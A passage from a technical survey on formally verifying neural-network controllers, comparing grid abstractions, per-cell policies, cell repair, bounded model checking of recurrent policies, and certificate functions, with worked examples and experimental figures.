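Comparisons between tools also depend on their settings. *Polyhedral Enclosures* reports that CORA, an established tool that propagates sets through the loop, failed on the cart and the vehicle. *Closing the Loop* took CORA's settings for each benchmark from the tool's own competition scripts, and with these CORA verified the cart in 2 seconds and the vehicle in 13. CORA was also faster than CLIPPER on the vehicle and both navigation problems, probably because CLIPPER's boxes fit poorly when the vehicle turns.

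A runtime measured from a small starting set leaves out part of the exponential growth in computation. The vehicle starts in a box only 0.05 units wide in each position coordinate, 0.01 radians in heading and 0.01 in speed. Covering a start area of 1 by 1 unit, with ranges of 0.1 for heading and speed, would take 40,000 such boxes. CLIPPER would take about five weeks to check them at 79 seconds per box. Larger boxes would reduce the number but make each proof harder, the same tradeoff as in choosing a grid's cell size.

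*Closing the Loop* also includes a case where the grid is small but the network is hard to analyze. A car must brake before it hits a stopped object, and its policy receives a camera image. The state has only two variables, distance and speed. A generative network produces the image from the distance and four bounded noise values, which may change at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the state space into 100 × 100 cells and unrolled up to three control steps. Their analysis took 374 GPU-hours, an average of over two minutes per cell, and left 3,868 cells neither proved safe nor shown to fail in simulation.

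CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those cells and left 2,752 open. A short calculation was enough for 1,105 of the settled cells, because it showed that drag would slow the car enough to keep it clear of the object even if the policy never braked. Analysing the network settled only 11 more.

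## Avoiding a large abstraction: simpler policies, bounded model checking and certificates

Most of the computation in a polytope abstraction comes from the solver queries for successor sets and from the number of cells. Engineers can avoid the solver by using a policy that is simple on every cell. Unrolling the closed loop for a limited number of steps, or searching for a function that proves the requirement directly, removes the need for cells.

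### Training a policy with one action per cell

In Trainify, a tool by Jin and colleagues, the network receives a cell instead of an exact state. For a system with n state variables, the network has 2n inputs, the lower and upper bounds of the cell that contains the current state. All states in the cell therefore get the same action, which the program finds by evaluating the network once.

What remains is to bound how the environment responds to a fixed action. In mountain car, take the cell with positions p from 0 to 0.2 and velocities v from 0 to 0.02. If the action there is 0.001, the next state is

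p' = p + v,

v' = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p).

The next position lies between 0 and 0.22, and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. The paper gives −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which would exclude real successors. The program then builds and checks the graph as with any other grid.

If the check fails, Trainify splits the cells in the counterexample only along variables that appear in the requirement, then resumes training on the finer cells. It does not test whether the counterexample is real, so a spurious one leads to extra training but not to a wrong proof.

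The requirements are in ACTL, a temporal logic that puts "on all paths" before every temporal operator. A formula with a single "always" or "eventually" means the same in ACTL as in LTL, but formulas with nested operators can differ. Suppose a system can stay forever in a state where p holds, or leave it, pass through one state where p fails, and then stay forever in a third state where p holds. Every run satisfies the LTL formula F G p. The ACTL version fails because a run that stays in the first state never reaches a point from which p always holds on all paths. A system that satisfies an ACTL formula also satisfies the corresponding LTL formula.

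The experiments covered six control problems with two to four state variables. All 16 checks passed, with verification times from about 1 second to 54 minutes per training round. Network size had little effect on verification time. Checking that the mountain car always reaches the top took 27 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and 29 seconds with 200. Verisig 2.0, which has to analyse the network, took 46 seconds and 3,709 seconds on conventionally trained policies of the same sizes.

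The loss of reward was small. Trainify's policies matched or beat the conventional ones in eight of ten cases. In the other two, both on a two-variable benchmark called B2, Trainify's policies had average rewards of −29 and −27, compared with −26 and −24 for the conventional ones.

The proofs assume exact observations, and the paper tests noise only in simulation. A proof with observation noise has to allow for readings that fall in a neighbouring cell. In the running example, let the policy output −0.4 for readings above 0.5, 0.4 for readings below −0.5, and 0 in between. From cell D (0.5 to 1), the action −0.4 leads to states between 0.1 and 0.9. States below 0.6 may also produce a reading below 0.5, in which case the action is 0 and the next state lies between 0.5 and 0.82. All successors of D therefore stay below 1, and the same holds on the negative side, so the policy is safe. To prove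 this, the program has to apply the neighbouring cell's action only to states below 0.6. If it applied that action to all of D, it would get an upper bound of 1.3 and raise the same false alarm as when it bounds the policy and the environment separately.

Constant actions can also make control less smooth. When x starts at 0.5 without noise, it settles near 0.625 under the original network, while this policy switches between 0 and −0.4 forever.

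### Extracting a table of actions from a trained network

*Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction* (Jin, Wang and Zhang, 2022) replaces an ordinary trained network with a table that has one action per cell. The method samples five states in each cell. If actions are discrete, the cell gets the action that the network chose for at least four of the five states, and the method samples again if there is no such action. If actions are continuous, the cell gets the average of the network's five outputs.

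Averaging can produce an action that the network never outputs. If the network steers left around an obstacle in one half of a cell and right in the other half, the averaged action is to go straight ahead, toward the obstacle.

A proof about the extracted policy does not cover the original network, even when the two look similar. In cell D of the running example, the network's outputs range from 0 to −0.5 under perfect readings, so the extracted action is about −0.25. Suppose it is exactly −0.25, and the extracted actions are 0.25 in cell A and 0 in the cells between. With perfect readings and process noise up to 0.1, x never exceeds 0.7 under this policy but can climb towards 0.75 under the network. The requirement "x is always at most 0.7" therefore holds for the extracted policy but not for the network.

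With reading errors up to 0.1, the network is safe but the extracted policy is not. Under the extracted policy, the state can move from 0.5 to 0.59, be read as 0.49, and go on to 0.808 without any correction. From there, the action −0.25 is too weak to counter a steady disturbance of 0.1, and x passes 1 nine steps later. Because the network and the table can behave differently, a safety proof about the table applies only if the table itself is deployed.

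The method copies cells with partly true predicates instead of using the must-and-may labels described earlier. If "x ≥ 0.6" holds in only part of cell D, the program makes one copy of D where the predicate is true and one where it is false, and gives both copies all of D's edges. This is sound because each real state matches one of the copies. The formula "x ≥ 0.6 or not x ≥ 0.6", which previously failed, now holds because one half is true in each copy. A cell with m undecided predicates needs 2ᵐ copies.

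The LTL checker Spot then gave these results:

| System | State variables | Requirement | Cells visited | Time | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | Eventually reaches the top | 1.2 million | 2,691 s | Yes |
| Pendulum | 2 | Angle always within ±π/2 | 728 | 5 s | Yes |
| Pendulum | 2 | Whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity eventually becomes positive | 728 | 6 s | No |
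| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | All variables always within ±2 | 1 million (the limit) | 2,731 s | For 24 steps only |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | The cars never collide | 9,721 | 154 s | Yes |

The paper attributes the failed pendulum check to paths that the abstraction added. Rewards over 500 test episodes were close to those of the original networks.

The platoon shows that seven variables can be manageable if runs visit only a small part of the state space. However, each proof covers runs from a single starting cell. For mountain car, that cell is 0.0001 wide in both position and velocity, so a 0.1-wide range of starting positions would contain 1,000 such cells at each velocity level.

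### A linear law for each region

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, object that nothing guarantees that an extracted policy, such as a decision tree, matches its network. They build the simple structure into the network before training. The network receives a cell and outputs coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ, and the action is

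a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ.

In one trained policy with four regions, the law for the region where both state variables are negative is roughly a = −0.17 − 1.74x₁ − 1.82x₂. An ordinary ReLU network is also piecewise affine, but training determines the number and location of its pieces, whereas here the designer chooses them in advance as boxes. The original policy of the running example already has this form, with regions that meet at −0.5 and 0.5.

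Linear laws need far fewer regions than constant actions to reach the same reward:

| System | State variables | Regions with constant actions | Regions with linear laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B2 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 254 | 16 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 412 | 1 |

With one region, the network outputs the same coefficients everywhere, so the trained policy is a single linear controller, which probably explains much of the good result on the quadrotor. LinCon, the tool, computed the quadrotor's reachable states for 15 steps in 1,054 seconds, while Polar and Verisig 2.0 reached their two-hour limit after two steps on a conventional network. LinCon took under 4 seconds on each of the six smaller benchmarks and was up to 438 times faster than Verisig 2.0. These figures compare different policies, so they show that the design is easier to verify, but not that LinCon would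 be faster on the same network.

Rewards were comparable and training took 6% to 30% longer on the four systems in the table. The proofs cover reaching a goal and avoiding danger within a limited number of steps, for systems without noise.

### Repairing individual cells

If a policy with one action per cell fails its check, retraining may fix the failure but introduce new ones elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a procedure that changes the policy only in the cells responsible. It works on controllers made of small lookup tables that a digital circuit can run directly. These controllers round their inputs, which divides the state space into finitely many cells, each with a constant action.

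The program tracks boxes of reachable states forward in time. When a box can enter the unsafe region, the program tries other actions in that box's cell. Changing the action there may be too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop. The program then goes back one step and looks for an action there that allows a safe continuation one step longer. Different repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original policy. After each repair, the program repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step affected.

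In the running example, one such repair changes the extracted action from −0.25 to −0.4 in D and from 0.25 to 0.4 in A.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure terminates and that any policy it certifies is safe in the given model, including between control steps. If the reachable boxes stop growing, the safety proof covers unlimited time. The procedure can end without a repair.

In a two-variable cruise-control problem, five trained policies crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for all time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because crashes carry a large penalty. The repair took 19 seconds when the program was given only the unsafe states and could use only full braking as a replacement. It took 2 seconds when the program was also told which states make a crash unavoidable.

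On a four-variable spacecraft-docking problem, the program certified three policies until docking, which took more than 850 steps of analysis. It changed no cells in one policy, 5 in another and 3,309 (less than 0.001%) in the third. A policy for a four-variable car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but failed the formal check at the third step. The program changed 39 cells and proved the new policy safe after 42 seconds, though this does not show whether the original failure was real but rare or a false alarm.

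The dynamics in these proofs contain no noise, and all three problems have at most four state variables.

### Unrolling the loop instead of dividing the state space

Bounded model checking searches runs of a limited length without dividing the states into cells. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply it to policies with memory. Such a policy is often a recurrent network, which passes a list of numbers h, its hidden state, to itself at the next step:

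(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(g(xₜ), hₜ),

xₜ₊₁ in τ(xₜ, aₜ).

Here r is the recurrent policy, g gives the observation, and τ gives the set of possible next states, without probabilities. τ can include process noise directly. But g gives only one value for each state, so sensor error has to be modeled as an extra state variable that can take any value within its bounds at each step.

A policy's memory would be a serious obstacle for a grid. A policy with 32 hidden numbers adds 32 dimensions, and splitting each into just two intervals would already give 4.3 billion cells. Unrolling needs only one more set of variables per time step.

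To check that an inequality holds at step t, the program creates variables for x₀, h₀, …, xₜ, hₜ, links each step to the next with the MILP constraints for the network and the environment, and searches for values that violate the inequality. Each step adds another copy of the network, so the solving time can grow exponentially with t. To reduce it, the program first propagates simple bounds through the steps, which fixes many neurons as on or off.

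This makes verification decidable for formulas with a time limit, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether the system satisfies the formula. "Within k steps" is a finite combination of "next" operators, so the formula reduces to linear inequalities at particular steps, combined with "and", "or" and "not". The parts of an "or" cannot be checked separately, because some runs may satisfy one part and the rest the other. The paper's lemma does not address this, but the theorem holds because one MILP can encode the negation of the whole formula along one unrolled run.

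Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable. A standard way to see why is that a piecewise linear loop with exact real numbers can simulate any computer program, so an algorithm that settled every case could also decide whether any program ever halts. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use methods that may return "unknown":

| Requirement | A proof can come from | A refutation can come from |
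|---|---|---|
| Always p | An invariant on which p holds | A finite run that violates p |
| Eventually p | A check that every run reaches p within k steps | A repeating run that never reaches p, or an invariant on which p is false |

### Repeating runs

To refute "eventually p", the program searches for a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state and hidden state while p stays false throughout. For example, one earlier requirement was that x always returns to the starting interval after rising above 0.5. From x = 0.5, an exact reading and w = 0 lead to 0.6. At 0.6, an exact reading gives the action −0.1, and w = −0.02 leads back to 0.6. This one-step loop can repeat forever, which gives a real run that refutes the requirement.

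The search can miss violating runs that never repeat a state. For example, the noise-free run from 0.5 violates the requirement but never repeats a state, because it approaches 0.625 without reaching it.

More seriously, the printed algorithm can report a violation where none exists. It computes the set of states that runs can occupy at each step without having reached p, and reports a violation if two of these sets overlap, but two different runs can cause an overlap. For example, let x' = x + 1, with starts between 0 and 1, and require that x eventually reaches 5. The sets for steps 0 and 1 share the state x = 1, so the algorithm reports a violation, although every run reaches 5 within five steps. A correct search must require two states on the same run to be equal, which adds one linear constraint to the MILP.

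### Invariants from both directions

An invariant is a set that contains all initial states and that no run can leave. One way to find an invariant is to grow the reachable sets from the initial states, as Bacci and colleagues do.

Hosseini and colleagues also give a method that starts with the whole state space and repeatedly computes where it can go. Suppose the state space of the running example is −2 to 2. After one step, every state lies between −1.1 and 1.1, and after two steps between −0.92 and 0.92. Runs from the initial interval stay within 0.7 of zero on their first step, so x always stays between −1 and 1 on those runs. The method finishes in two steps because the policy pulls distant states strongly towards zero. It would not help in a system where some states outside the safe region can stay there.

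### What unrolling achieved in experiments

On cart-pole, the program proved that one recurrent policy with two layers of 16 units meets all four angle limits over unlimited time, taking 5 to 12 seconds per limit. For a policy with a single layer of 32 units, it proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two of the looser ones. A proof for the strictest limit also covers the looser ones, so it makes sense to start with the strictest.

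"Eventually" requirements took longer to check. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* reports experiments on a pendulum that has to swing upright. For a 20-unit policy, searches of up to 20 steps took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds. For a policy with two layers of 10 units, one of four checks finished within the 10,000-second limit. If the implementation uses the overlap test described above, any violations it reports here need confirmation.

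A policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units controlled a lunar lander in wind. Checking the lander's angle at step 10 took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for MILP without the preliminary bounds. From step 4 on, the paper's figures show a speedup of about 1.3 to 4 times, although it describes the improvement as an order of magnitude. In a task with two or four cooperating agents, the checking time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, up to nine.

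The nested formulas in these experiments, such as "always eventually reach a landmark", all have time limits. The experiments replace nonlinear dynamics with piecewise linear approximations. A proof holds for the original equations only if the model's noise covers the approximation error.

### Proving a requirement with a certificate

A certificate is a function on the states whose values prove a property of every run. Lyapunov functions, which engineers have long used to prove that a system settles at a resting point, are an example. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, argues that certificates can reduce the explosion in the number of states because they require no finite graph. Finding the function then becomes the difficult part.

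For safety, a function B is a certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(x') ≤ 0 for every successor x', under all allowed noise.

By induction, no run reaches an unsafe state. In the running example, B(x) = |x| − 0.9 works because the highest successor of any state up to 0.9 is 0.88, and the negative side is symmetric. The set where B(x) ≤ 0 is an invariant, so a safety certificate resembles an abstraction with one cell whose shape can be chosen freely.

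For "eventually" requirements, the certificate is a ranking function. It is never negative, and it falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the goal is reached. For the earlier requirement that x eventually falls to 0.88 or below, where a self-loop blocked the proof, the function V(x) = x is enough. The highest successor of any x above 0.88 is 0.2x + 0.7, so x falls by at least

0.8x − 0.7 ≥ 0.004

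per step. It can do so at most 30 times between 1 and 0.88. The true maximum is lower, but the proof needs no splitting and no special treatment of loops.

A certificate can even prove a property that no finite conservative abstraction can. An example is the earlier requirement that noise-free runs starting above 0 eventually exceed 0.5. While x is at most 0.5, each step multiplies it by 1.2, so

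V(x) = log(0.5/x) / log(1.2)

falls by exactly 1 per step. This proves the requirement from every positive start. A typical neural certificate would not be able to do this. A continuous network has a largest value on the interval from 0 to 0.5, and a fixed fall per step would then imply a deadline for all starts, which does not exist.

### Finding the function and checking it everywhere

Abate describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a neural network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states. The verifier then searches the whole domain for a state that breaks a condition, using an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula with arithmetic. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and retrains the network.

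Suppose the learner in the running example proposes B(x) = |x| − 0.7. The verifier finds that x = 0.7 can move to 0.84, where B is positive. The next proposal, |x| − 0.85, fails because 0.85 can move to 0.87. The proposal |x| − 0.9 passes. The two counterexamples disproved the proposed functions, but the system was safe. If the learner never succeeds, the engineer does not know whether the requirement fails or the search was inadequate.

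The verifier must check every state in the domain and every allowed value of d and w. Its query for the third condition contains the policy, the environment and two copies of the certificate, one at x and one at x'. The solver may have to split this query many times, so high dimensions can still make verification slow even without a grid. Abate says that scalable solvers are acutely needed. Some researchers replace the solver with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples, which avoids the splitting but no longer proves the property for every state.

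The learner does not have to be reliable, because the verifier checks its output. *LLM2Cert (2026)*, for instance, uses language models to propose certificates and checks them with SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean.

Abate mainly studies systems with random noise, where the certificate only has to fall on average. This is used to prove that the system reaches its goal with probability 1, or to bound the probability of failure. Such proof rules exist for safety, reaching a goal, returning to a region infinitely often, and more generally for the properties that automata on infinite runs can express, which include LTL. The noise in this method is bounded, so the conditions must instead hold for its worst values.

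### Choosing between the approaches

The table compares the approaches as the works discussed here use them:

| | Polytope abstraction | Simple policy on each cell | Unrolling | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | All of LTL | LTL or ACTL with constant actions; reach-avoid with linear laws | All of LTL with time limits; some requirements without | A separate rule for each kind of property |
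| Unlimited time | Yes | With constant actions, if the set of visited cells is complete | Only if it finds an invariant or a repeating run | Yes |
| Noise | Any sequence within bounds | None in the proofs | Bounded, as choices of the environment | Bounded or random |
| Result of a failed check | A path of cells, possibly spurious | A path or box, possibly spurious | A real run of the model, if the constraints are exact | A state where the proposed function fails |
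| Main limit | Number of cells and edges | Restricted policy, and still a grid | Number of steps | Finding and checking the function |

Giving a policy one action per cell is attractive while the policy is still under development, because verification then no longer depends on the size of the network. If the policy is already in use and cannot be changed, unrolling is the natural first test, especially for a policy with memory, since one short failing run is enough to show that the policy violates its specification. Unrolling is less useful when failures take hundreds of steps to develop.

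A certificate is a good choice when the requirement has a simple form and the system has too many variables for a grid. The abstraction is better for a complicated LTL formula, because the model checker handles every formula in the same way and can reuse the graph for a new formula if the cells fit that formula's predicates.

The approaches can also support each other. The earlier test of a reported path is a form of unrolling, because it uses one copy of the network per step. A successful safety check on an abstraction produces a certificate, namely the function that is 0 on reachable cells and 1 elsewhere. A second program can confirm the certificate by checking that no successor of a reachable cell lies outside the reachable set, without relying on the program that built the graph.
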